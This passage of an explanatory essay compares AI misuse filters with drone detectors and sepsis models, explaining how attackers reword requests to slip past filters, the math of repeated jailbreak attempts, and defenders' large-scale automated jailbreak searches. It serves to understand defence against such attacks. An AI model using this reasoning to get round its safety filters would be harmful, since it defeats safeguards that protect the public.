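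Patients also don't adapt to defeat a model, although their illnesses vary and doctors change their habits. If a sepsis model detects 60% of cases this year, a hospital with similar patients and procedures can reasonably expect it to detect about 60% next year. The woman in Tempe wasn't exploiting a weakness in Uber's software either. For both systems, average performance on representative cases is useful evidence, and local retraining can bring a lasting improvement. For a drone detector or a misuse filter, the weakest case matters more than the average because attackers will look for it.

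Drone detectors and misuse filters both face opponents who use disguises, but physical changes to a drone have side effects, as the jet engines did, whereas a person can reword a request in many ways with almost no effort. The main constraint on rewording is that the answer has to remain useful. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises that had got past older filters, the language model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The group expects attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

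Repeated attempts are also far cheaper in software. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each drone has a 10% chance of getting through, an attacker needs 22 for a 90% chance that at least one does, and will lose about 20. Testers found a weakness in Anthropic's filter at a rate of one per 198,000 attempts. At that rate, a software attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 198,000 attempts. A program can make many attempts overnight, and a method that works is free to copy. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but people learn from failures, and companies can look for suspicious patterns across conversations and close accounts.

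Defenders can automate the search too. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6, and said it would keep searching during deployment. A counter-drone team can't test on that scale, because every realistic test needs an aircraft, a pilot and airspace.
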